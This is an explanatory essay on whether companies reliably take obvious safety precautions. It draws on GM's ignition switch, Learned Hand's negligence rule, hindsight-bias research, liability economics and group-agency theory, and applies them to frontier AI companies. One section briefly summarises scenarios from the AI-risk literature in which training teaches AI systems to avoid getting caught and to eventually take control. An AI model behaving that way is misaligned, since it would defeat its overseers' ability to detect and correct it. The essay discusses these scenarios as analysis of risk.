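# Do companies reliably take obvious safety precautions?

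## What is the claim, and what counts as an obvious precaution?

A safety precaution is a step that lowers the chance or size of an accident and costs money, time or performance. Companies take many precautions willingly, but they also skip some that look cheap and sensible. Critics have long argued that companies, left to themselves, tend to skip precautions they know about and could easily afford, even when most of their employees mean well. The argument developed around cars, chemicals and aircraft, and now extends to frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of their leaders say the technology could cause a catastrophe.

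Critics have in mind cases like General Motors' ignition switch. In 2002 GM began producing a switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "Run" position, which cut the engine and could disable the front airbags. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015), GM engineers knew before production that a prototype did not meet the company's own specification for turning resistance, and the engineer in charge approved the part anyway. Drivers reported stalls in 2004 and 2005. GM turned down a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and sent its dealers advice instead. Its stated reason in 2005 was that no solution made "an acceptable business case". At a 2014 hearing, which the House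 Committee on Energy and Commerce published as *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), Representative Diana DeGette put the added cost of a rejected fix at 57 cents. By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, while Bloomberg's *GM to pay $900 million after probe into faulty ignition* (2015) reported at least 124 linked to the switch.

### The argument in steps

To get from cases like GM's to a claim about companies in general takes three premises and a conclusion.

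1. A company acts as a unit. It forms aims and makes decisions that need not match those of its members, which makes it what philosophers call a group agent.
2. The company's incentives differ from its employees' wishes. Sales, costs and fines reach its accounts, and much of the harm to strangers never does.
3. Short horizons, badly chosen or badly rewarded leaders, and the belief that a rival will win if the company slows down all push its decisions toward skipping precautions.
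4. So the company skips precautions, obvious ones included, unless outsiders make skipping costly through law, inspection, lawsuits, insurance, publicity or customer demands.

GM fits the first premise fairly well. The lawyer Anton Valukas, who ran the company's internal inquiry, described committee after committee studying the switch over 11 years. He wrote that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility" (quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*).

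The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Pressures to take precautions can outweigh the pressures to skip them, and companies face some of these even without a regulator, because an accident can make them lose customers, staff and equipment, and occasionally put them out of business. How much a company skips depends on which pressures are stronger in its case. People can therefore accept all three premises and still disagree widely about the conclusion, and they defend at least three versions of it.

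### Sometimes, systematically, or nearly always

The weakest version of the claim is that companies sometimes skip obvious precautions. A single well-documented case proves it, and refuting it would require showing that every apparent case was mistaken. Hardly anyone disputes this version, but it does little to settle whether companies are reliable, since it would be true even if they skipped one obvious precaution in a million.

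The systematic version of the claim is that companies regularly skip obvious precautions when these are costly and nobody outside the company is watching. This version bears on reliability because a company is reliable only if it takes obvious precautions in nearly all cases, and costly, unwatched cases test this. A list of disasters cannot establish the systematic version, because investigators report on the valve that failed and not on the valves that technicians replaced on time, so the published record has no count of precautions taken. Better evidence comes from comparing similar firms under strict and lax inspection, one industry before and after a new rule, or steps that customers can see with steps they cannot. The systematic version would be wrong if companies took costly, unwatched precautions about as often as watched ones.

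The sweeping version of the claim is that companies skip nearly every precaution unless someone forces them to take it. Evidence that companies under no outside pressure take hardly any precautions would support this version. Evidence that companies regularly take costly precautions that no law, insurer or customer demanded would refute it.

GM does not fit the sweeping version well. Representative Tim Murphy told the House hearing that GM had instructed its supplier in 2005 to make the switch harder to turn, and the company approved a new switch in 2006. The federal car-safety regulator had not asked for the change and was not looking at the switch. But customers had been complaining since 2003, and the repair was incomplete. DeGette said the new part still missed GM's specification, and GM left the old part in the cars it had already sold. A partial precaution under mild pressure is roughly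 what the systematic version predicts. The hearing also gives reason not to count a regulator's mere existence as outside pressure, because the agency considered investigating the cars' airbag failures in 2007 and 2010 and declined both times.

### Three tests for "obvious"

All of these versions depend on the word "obvious", which is easy to apply too broadly once people have died. A precaution counts as obvious if people knew of it before the accident, it cost little compared with the expected harm, and either insiders urged it or it was standard in comparable work.

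The test of cheapness has a legal ancestor. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule for negligence that courts and textbooks still use. Let B be the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. A defendant who left the precaution untaken is liable if

B < P × L.

If a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P should be the reduction in probability. "Cheap beside the expected harm" is a stricter test than Hand's, because B has to be so far below P × L that an honest mistake about P would not change which is larger.

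At 57 cents each, better parts for all 2.59 million cars that GM eventually recalled would have cost about $1.5 million, leaving tooling aside. That is cheap if the engineers had reason to expect the change to prevent even one death. GM knew of the fix, and the part missed the company's own specification, which is a clear standard to judge it by. The probability of harm, P, is harder to settle, because prosecutors wrote that the engineers had decided the switch was not a safety concern and made their choice on that basis. Someone who regards a stalled engine as a nuisance would not expect a better part to save lives. GM's later delay is not open to the same doubt. By the spring of 2012 the company knew that the switch could disable airbags, and it then took about 20 months to tell the regulator, when the legal limit was five days.

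It is harder to judge whether the engineers in 2005 should have seen the danger, especially for a reader who already knows about the deaths.

### Hindsight bias

Psychologists call this difficulty hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. He randomly assigned each student to one of five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence that reported an outcome as fact, a different one for each group, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how probable each outcome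 had been.

In an experiment by Fischhoff, students who weren't told how a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory, compared with 57.2 percent among students who had read that the British won. Students who wrongly believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4 percent chance, up from 21.3 percent among those not told the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students who had been told an outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he asked 80 students who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

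Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists two failures and one success, a 2021 study with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilian participants and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The wider literature gives the bias more support. Researchers have found it in medicine, law and safety engineering, as Fischhoff recounts in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), and warning people about it makes no discernible difference. So the bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a good deal with the task.

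Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments about a precaution. They told 76 Stanford undergraduates about a city that had built a drawbridge and could pay $100,000 a year for a winter operator, who would raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so by Hand's rule the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. Some participants heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24 percent of them chose to hire the operator. Others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 57 percent of them said the city should have hired one. In another version of the trial, the judge cautioned participants about hindsight and told them to imagine other outcomes, but 56 percent still found against the city.

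Hindsight bias is a serious problem for anyone who collects corporate disasters and calls the missing step obvious, especially when the decision was close. The bridge case was very close, because the most common estimates of the flood risk were 5 and 15 percent, on either side of the cut-off, and a small shift was enough to reverse the verdict. In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and at most multiplied them by 3.5. If that carried over to accidents, a precaution that seems in hindsight to have cost a hundredth of the expected harm would still be worth taking after a generous correction, but one that seems to have cost half of it might not be. Rare accidents may need a larger correction, because the effect was larger for less likely outcomes, and none of Fischhoff's outcomes was nearly as rare as a plane crash.

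The gap between the two groups also doesn't prove that the people who judged beforehand were right. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a foresight bias, a tendency to assume that what hasn't happened yet won't happen. Critics say people inside companies make much the same mistake. A partial remedy is to rely on documents that predate the accident, such as test results, internal warnings, written specifications, and records of what competitors ordinarily did.

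### Who holds which view about AI

The AI catastrophe that most worries the critics has not happened, so hindsight cannot inflate estimates of P. But people disagree about what P is and how much any particular step would lower it.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Vojtech Kovarik made a stark version of the argument. To a company that cared only about money, bankruptcy and the end of the world would be equally bad, so it could rationally risk ending the world to avoid bankruptcy, even if every one of its employees would rather it didn't. Kovarik meant this to show that such a company is possible, and left open how strongly this incentive affects real AI companies.

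Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far less tentative, concluding that no AI developer is "even mildly cautious or rigorous". The online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, which responds to the hope that careless firms will lose to their competitors. They write that "corner-cutting is often competitive", citing Volkswagen and Boeing, which are still giants of their industries after an emissions fraud and two fatal crashes, respectively. A companion piece, *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, compares AI companies with American air traffic control, which handles more than 44,000 flights a day with about one fatal accident a year, and with NASA, which accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a launch. By contrast, Dario Amodei,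 the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

For AI, at least, that is close to the sweeping version of the claim. The contrast is striking, but it supports less than they claim. NASA and the aviation authority are public bodies, so we can't infer from their record what companies do when left alone. Amodei's figure is also a forecast about a whole technology, while NASA's is a limit on a single launch.

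Other writers have assumed that companies will make some effort at safety and have asked whether it would be enough. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra described a scenario in which a company makes a "naive safety effort" by training its model to be "behaviorally safe", meaning that it behaves well as far as its trainers can check. She argued that this path would probably still end with AI systems taking control. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told a similar story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023). In it, companies train away embarrassing false and offensive answers because they need a product they can sell. Observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety, while the training teaches the systems to avoid getting caught.

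Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) is a hopeful counterpart to that story, and the best-known case for expecting basic measures to help a lot. The measures include using AI "watchdogs" to criticize other AIs, attacking a model hard in tests to expose its faults (red-teaming), and training on a model's internal states. Karnofsky suggested that companies might invest heavily in red-teaming for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding behaviour that brings lawsuits. He gave the world a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding AI takeover even if people worried about it made little special effort. By 2025 he was working at Anthropic, and so had a stake in the answer. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that a company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. According to his interviewer, Rob Wiblin,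 his odds of a good outcome if humanity stays reckless had become roughly even.

Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* predicts that society's handling of AI risk will look like a "dumpster fire", with good measures left unused and reckless people inside even the best companies. His view of how companies will behave is fairly close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, but they disagree about how much a few easy, imperfect steps could improve safety. Karnofsky thinks possibly a lot, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that no amount of care would suffice with present methods. Fewer people are optimistic that companies will meet more demanding standards. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 forecast, for example, is the title of his piece, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*.

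Only the dispute over conduct can be checked against what companies have done so far. If ordinary self-interest drives AI companies' precautions, they should be quick to fix whatever loses customers or brings lawsuits, and slow to deal with dangers that neither customers nor courts can see.

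## When does a precaution pay for the company itself?

A company that cared only about its own finances would still take some precautions, because accidents are expensive. How far it would go depends on how much of the harm it would pay for. One starting point is Learned Hand's rule, under which a precaution is justified if its burden, B, is less than P × L. Here P is the reduction in the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if one happens.

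The rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand, 1947), a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a New York pier shortly after men from a tug had adjusted their lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear a third of its loss from the sinking.

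The value of a precaution under the rule depends on which other precautions people have already taken. Feldman and Kim (2002), in *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, give an example in which two people face a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost $1,000. One can remove the risk for $60, and the other can halve it for $40. Either step is worth taking if neither person has acted yet. But once the second person has halved the risk, spending $60 to remove the rest would prevent only $50 of expected loss.

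### Harm that falls on other people

In Hand's rule, L is the whole harm, whoever suffers it. A company looking after its own finances counts only the part it would bear itself. Economists call the harm it causes to others an externality. An explosion at a refinery destroys the owner's property, but it may also kill people who live nearby, and their deaths cost the owner nothing unless somebody makes it pay.

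Suppose a company can spend $20 million on a step that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The step reduces expected harm by 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, so its net benefit to society is $30 million. If the courts would make the company pay for all the harm, its expected liability would also fall by $50 million, and it would take the step. If victims could recover only 30 percent of their losses, perhaps because many couldn't prove what had hurt them, the company's expected liability would fall by $15 million, which is less than the step's cost, and it wouldn't take the step.

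Lawsuits can close this gap in principle, since a company that expects to pay for all the harm has as much reason to prevent it as everyone else does. But that works only if the company has enough money to pay.

### Harm larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if its assets can't cover the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell also gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that shouldn't be built at all.

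If the company in the earlier example has only $1 billion to lose, the step saves it 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million. It would be paying $20 million to save $5 million, so it skips a step that would have saved society $50 million. The gap grows with the size of the accident:

| Harm if the accident happens | What the step saves society | What it saves a company with $1 billion to lose |
|---|---|---|
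| $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $5 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 million |

For a $1 billion accident, the step isn't worth $20 million to the company or to society. Above $4 billion, it is worth that much to society but still not to the company, however bad the accident.

Shavell's model covers the more usual case in which a company can choose how much to spend on care. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident (which falls as x rises), L the harm and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, but a company that is indifferent to risk and must pay for any accident it causes minimises x + p(x)y. It spends on care until another dollar would reduce its expected payments by only a dollar. If the harm is ten times its assets, that last dollar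 prevents ten dollars of expected harm. Companies with very few assets take no care at all.

The problem is milder when companies owe damages only for negligence, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. Suppose a court would treat the $20 million step as proper care, and a company that skips it faces a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The company would then take the step if it had more than $2 billion to lose. If it had to pay for every accident, it would take the step only if it had more than $4 billion to lose. This advantage depends on courts knowing what proper care is, which is harder with a new technology.

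The judgment-proof problem mainly affects small companies, thinly funded subsidiaries of large ones, and accidents so big that no company could pay for them. It does not excuse large companies for most of the precautions they skip. A company worth $100 billion could pay for a $10 billion accident, so it has good reason to prevent one if it expects to have to pay.

### Bankruptcy and the end of the world

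Kovarik describes the extreme case, a company that cares only about money and so finds bankruptcy as bad as the end of the world. If releasing an AI system carried a 10 percent chance of ending the world and holding it back carried an 11 percent chance of bankruptcy, such a company should, by its own standards, release the system.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on its assumptions, especially that the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy. The company's owners and staff would die along with everyone else, and nearly all of them would much rather lose their shares or their jobs. Even an investor who cared only about money would usually consider the end of the world worse, because most large investors own shares in many companies. One bankruptcy would cost them a small part of their wealth, while the end of the world would cost them all of it.

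Companies also pursue things other than money. Kovarik acknowledged that some pressures inside a company favour doing good or following its stated mission, but expected profit to have more influence when competition and the financial stakes are greater. Employees may also believe that their company's survival makes the world safer, because a more careless rival would take its place. That belief could lead them to the same risky decision as the profit motive would.

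Kovarik's case shows that a company's financial incentive to prevent an accident stops growing once the accident is bad enough to bankrupt it. Any extra caution about still larger disasters has to come from the people involved, or from outsiders who can impose costs before the accident happens. The case doesn't show that a real company would risk a global catastrophe to stay in business.

### What accidents cost companies

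Accidents cost companies money through more than lawsuits. Customers may leave, and investors who expect this will sell their shares. Economists estimate these losses by comparing a company's share price around the time of the bad news with the price they would have expected given how the rest of the market moved.

Recalls seem to reduce car makers' share value less than an early study suggested. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that car makers lost an average of 2.48 percent of their share value around a recall, more than the recall itself cost. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in a re-examination under the same title, corrected the data and dropped recalls that overlapped with others. The average loss shrank to 0.31 percent, which they couldn't distinguish from chance. An undergraduate thesis by Stephan (2018), *The Impact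 of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, found no average effect across 201 recalls of at least 250,000 cars each. Investors may expect car makers to have recalls from time to time.

Results for other products vary widely. *Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024), a review of the research, reports losses ranging from 0.24 to 17.36 percent, some studies that found no loss, and one that found a gain of 6.06 percent. Nobody had yet combined the results in a meta-analysis. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic) estimates that reputation accounts for 8.3 percent of a company's value, but that even with its effect on product quality, welfare reaches only 26 percent of the best achievable level. Those figures come from a model fitted to share-price reactions to recalls, and the earlier studies disagreed about those reactions.

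Even a large penalty for recalls would have mixed effects on safety, because a recall is itself a precaution. A company can avoid the penalty by making safer products or by keeping quiet about dangerous ones. Astvansh and colleagues suggest that managers may hold back voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent.

Crashes and explosions are better evidence because they are much harder to hide. The penalty for airlines seems small. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines, and found only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Share values fell, but by very little compared with the total cost to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average fall as $4.5 million. Even if a life were worth only $1 million,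 far less than regulators now assume, a crash that killed 100 people would do $100 million of harm in deaths alone.

Aircraft makers lose more. In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, Chalk (1987) estimated that they lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of the loss. Airlines choosing their next aircraft are expert customers with a lot to lose, so makers have to worry about their reputations.

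The largest penalties are in the chemical industry. *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examines 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value within two days, and worse accidents cost them more. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna estimated that each casualty was associated with a loss of $164 million, and a release of toxic chemicals with a loss of $1 billion. American regulators typically value a life saved at around $10 million, so on these figures a chemical company has ample financial reason to prevent deaths. The losses probably include the damaged plants and the lawsuits and fines that investors expected, so they don't show what companies would lose if they faced no lawsuits or fines.

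### Customers and strangers

How much a company's reputation suffers seems to depend on whom it has harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British firms that regulators had punished for financial misconduct. The firms' reputational losses, measured by their share prices, were nearly nine times the fines, but firms that had harmed third parties rather than customers or investors suffered no such losses. In an earlier version of the study, fines for harming third parties had, if anything, a slightly positive effect on share prices.

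The results are similar for pollution, which mostly harms strangers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they owed in legal penalties, so damage to their reputations can explain little of the loss. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* covered 73 events involving power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992 and found no significant market reaction overall.

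This is probably because customers who hear about a dangerous product worry that it will hurt them next, and can buy something else. People who live downstream of a factory may not be customers of the company, so they can't stop buying from it. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harming third parties than for harming customers or investors.

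However, a company's customers aren't always protected, because they can reward a precaution only if they can see it, or at least see its results and trace them to the right company. Nobody in a GM showroom could tell that an ignition switch fell short of the company's specification.

### What insurance adds

Insurers can sometimes check precautions that customers can't see. An insurer that inspects a factory's sprinklers and charges less when they work gives the owner a reason to maintain them. Shavell's analysis suggests that this works best for equipment, which is easy to inspect, and less well for behaviour. If an insurer can't tell how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators, insurance will weaken the utility's reason to train them, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes. Shavell (2005) noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that legally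 required insurance has the same problem.

The companies that could do the most harm relative to their assets have the least reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 bought full insurance against a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Going without insurance is cheaper, and someone who doesn't mind risk is always better off doing so.

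### Competition among companies that use AI

AI companies had to decide for themselves whether many precautions were worthwhile, because the law did not require those precautions. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that most initiatives to manage AI risks were still voluntary. Competition can give companies a reason to invest in safety, although it is often said to make them careless.

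*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies next decide how much further training to add, and then how much to sell.

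In the model, an agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / n^β,

where n is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b is the size of the accident costs that more data can reduce, β is how quickly they fall as data accumulate, and a is everything else. Safer chatbots are therefore cheaper to run. An agency that lowers its costs takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. It counts the whole gain when deciding how much to spend, and ends up investing more than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole.

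Suppose five agencies sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the accident costs that data can reduce. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency would want about 53 percent more safety data than would maximise industry profit. But adding rivals doesn't always increase safety, because it also shrinks each agency's profits and gives it less reason to invest.

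The provider's safety training helps every agency at once, but the provider earns only the part of the benefit that it can recover through fees, which is half with subscription fees and equal bargaining power. It may therefore invest too little even to maximize the industry's total profit, although all the companies would be better off if the agencies paid it to do more.

Tsoy's result is encouraging about mistakes that embarrass a business in front of its customers. It is much less informative about public safety, because companies can spend more on precautions than would maximise industry profit and still spend far too little once harm to other people is counted. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. When frontier AI companies sell their models to other businesses, they are also in the provider's position,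 where the incentive is weaker.

### Which precautions self-interest supports

A company has good financial reasons to take precautions that:

- protect its own staff, equipment and ability to keep operating, such as preventing fires in its own plant;
- prevent faults that customers notice and can blame on it, such as a chatbot that insults them;
- reassure expert buyers who inspect what they buy, as airlines do with aircraft;
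- lower its insurance premiums by more than they cost, because the insurer can check them;
- prevent harm for which it expects to pay in court and has the money to do so.

It has much weaker financial reasons to take precautions that:

- mainly protect strangers who are unlikely to win compensation;
- prevent harm that nobody could trace to the company;
- depend on behaviour that customers and insurers can't observe, such as careful training or honest internal testing;
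- mostly benefit other companies that won't pay for them;
- make a disaster less likely when even a much smaller one would bankrupt the company.

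## How can a company act carelessly when its employees are careful?

Most engineers don't want to hurt strangers, whether or not the strangers can sue. But a company makes decisions through votes, committees, budgets and habits, and careful people can follow all of these and still produce a careless result. Conscientious employees therefore can't simply overrule weak financial incentives.

### When a group disagrees with its members

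*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives the standard account of group agents. It defines an agent as anything that has aims and a picture of the world, and acts on the two together. A company can fit that definition because it has targets, forecasts and procedures for acting on them. List and Pettit also argue that a company's views can differ from those of most of its members, even when the members settle everything by majority vote.

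Imagine three directors deciding whether to install a safety fix. They agree that the company should install it only if the hazard is serious and the fix works.

| Director | Is the hazard serious? | Does the fix work? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's reasoning is consistent. Ben votes no because he thinks the fix is useless, and Carla votes no because she thinks the hazard is minor. Yet if the board voted on all three questions, its official position would be that the hazard is serious, the fix works, and the company should not install it.

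Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells his example, in which three employees consider giving up some pay to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious enough, the measure is effective enough and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority thinks each condition is met, but every employee thinks one of them is not, so all three vote against the measure.

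The dilemma needn't be rare. If each of three directors independently had a 70 percent chance of answering yes to each of the first two questions, the dilemma would arise about 13 percent of the time. It is probably less common among real directors, because they hear the same presentations and influence one another.

A board could avoid the contradiction by changing how it votes. Pettit contrasts two procedures in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. Members can discuss the reasons and then vote on the conclusion, or they can vote on each reason and let those votes decide the conclusion. Ana, Ben and Carla would reject the fix under the first procedure and install it under the second.

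Voting on the reasons isn't always safer than voting on the conclusion, though. Suppose three managers should launch a product only if all three parts are sound, and each manager distrusts a different part. If they vote part by part, every part passes two to one and the launch goes ahead, although all three believe something is wrong with the product. A single vote on whether to launch would have stopped it. Voting on the conclusion makes it harder to approve anything that needs several reasons at once, so it helps prevent unsafe launches but can also block safety fixes.

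No cleverer voting rule gets rid of the problem entirely. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question only by the members' answers to that question, and treats all questions alike.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of opinions.

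Companies usually don't weigh everyone's opinion equally, because the chief executive's counts for more, and few settle safety questions by a formal majority vote. The dilemma shows that a group can reject a precaution even when a majority of its members accepts each reason for it, but more ordinary mechanisms probably account for most of the precautions that companies skip.

### How employees' worries get lost

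Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025) lists ways in which a company could follow its financial interests against its employees' wishes. Some are direct, such as very high pay and managers' legal duty to shareholders. Most don't require anyone to plan them, because companies whose habits happen to help profits tend to outlast the others. Kovarik asked which of these mechanisms matter in practice, and an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied in detail. The reply is one person's guess about one company, but it is more informative than the list because leogao rejects some of the mechanisms.

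Leogao called selective hiring "very real", since many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI. This can leave a company full of sincere people who underestimate the danger. Suppose a project carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, and qualified people's honest estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent. If only those who put the risk below 5 percent take the job, the staff's average estimate will be 2.5 percent, and none of them will think they are being reckless.

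Growth can have the same effect even if no one leaves or changes their mind. According to leogao, OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. If 40 of a company's 100 employees are worried, and the company doubles in size each year with one in ten new hires worried, the worried share falls to 25 percent after one year and 17.5 percent after two.

Worried people also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics. Leogao wrote that most colleagues who left over extinction risk had felt sidelined or unhappy, and that OpenAI seldom dismissed anyone for such concerns. The one arguable case, Leopold Aschenbrenner's, was complicated. Another commenter objected that a company that deters worried applicants and sidelines worried employees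 has filtered them out anyway. The objection seems right about the effect, but it doesn't show that anyone intended it.

Kovarik also suggested that a company could keep information in separate compartments. If recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk know one each, nobody recognises it. Leogao doubted that this explained much about who at OpenAI worried and who didn't. But he added that teams in large companies stop talking to each other by default, and that getting them to change course takes a lot of work from senior managers. GM's ignition switch shows how harmful ordinary separation can be. According to Valukas's inquiry, engineers who treated stalling as a nuisance didn't understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 crash report, and GM had a copy in its files for years.

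GM's many committees illustrate the related problem of divided responsibility. More reviewers should catch more faults if each looks as carefully as they would alone, but they can catch fewer if each relies on the others. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, while five who rely on each other miss 70 percent each. If their mistakes are independent, the five together will miss 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, of faults, which is more than the one careful reviewer would miss.

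Budgets and promotions also affect which dangers employees work on. Leogao wrote that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, gets much more support at OpenAI if it also makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product already on sale. We would expect this from a company acting in its financial interest. An employee who wants to work on a more distant danger therefore has a reason to present it as a product problem, or to work on a product problem instead.

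Employees who see the danger clearly may still go along. Someone who objects to a project may expect managers to give the work to a colleague. Refusing is then worthwhile only if

q × V > c,

where q is the chance that the refusal changes the outcome, V is how much the employee values that change, and c is what refusing would cost them. Someone who values stopping a project at $2 million and would lose $200,000 by refusing needs a better than 10 percent chance of making a difference. Twenty engineers who could stop the project together might each keep working on it for this reason. Kovarik points out that a lone refusal still has some effect, because it causes delay and usually means a less skilled replacement.

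The same reasoning applies to whole companies. Leogao had heard colleagues say that if OpenAI stopped, some other company would do the work. Another commenter thought employees' greater trust in their own company than in its rivals was at least as important as this argument, and found it worrying that people at so many AI companies had that trust. They can't all be right that their company is better than whoever would replace it. If rivals would split a closed company's business equally, at least one company must be no better than the average of the others. But the belief could be true at every other company, so its popularity is only weak evidence against it.

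### How safe practices drift

All of these mechanisms could operate on a single decision, but others work over years, through changes too small for anyone to object to. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as moving around inside three limits. The organisation runs out of money past the first, staff have more work than they can do past the second, and an accident happens past the third. Managers push work away from the financial limit by asking for savings, and workers push it away from the workload limit by finding easier methods, which together move it toward an accident.

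The drift usually goes like this:

1. Managers see costs every month and accidents almost never, so they ask for savings.
2. Workers find a quicker way to do the job, often by dropping a check that seems to do nothing.
3. No accident follows, and the quicker way becomes the normal way.
4. The next saving starts from there.
5. Eventually someone makes an ordinary slip, and the checks that used to catch it are gone.

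Backup systems make the drift hard to notice. Suppose a dangerous fault arises once a month and three independent checks each miss one fault in ten. All three will miss the same fault about once in 83 years. If the staff drop one check, accidents become ten times as frequent, about one every eight years. A manager who approved the change and watched for two years would still have a 79 percent chance of seeing no accident, and might reasonably conclude that the check had been a waste of time.

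One of Rasmussen's examples was the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer responsible for checking them had left for another post, as officers routinely did to keep to the schedule, and the captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge. Captains had already asked the company for a warning light, but managers dismissed the idea. Rasmussen stressed that the people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and set the timetable had each made choices that seemed sensible given their own jobs.

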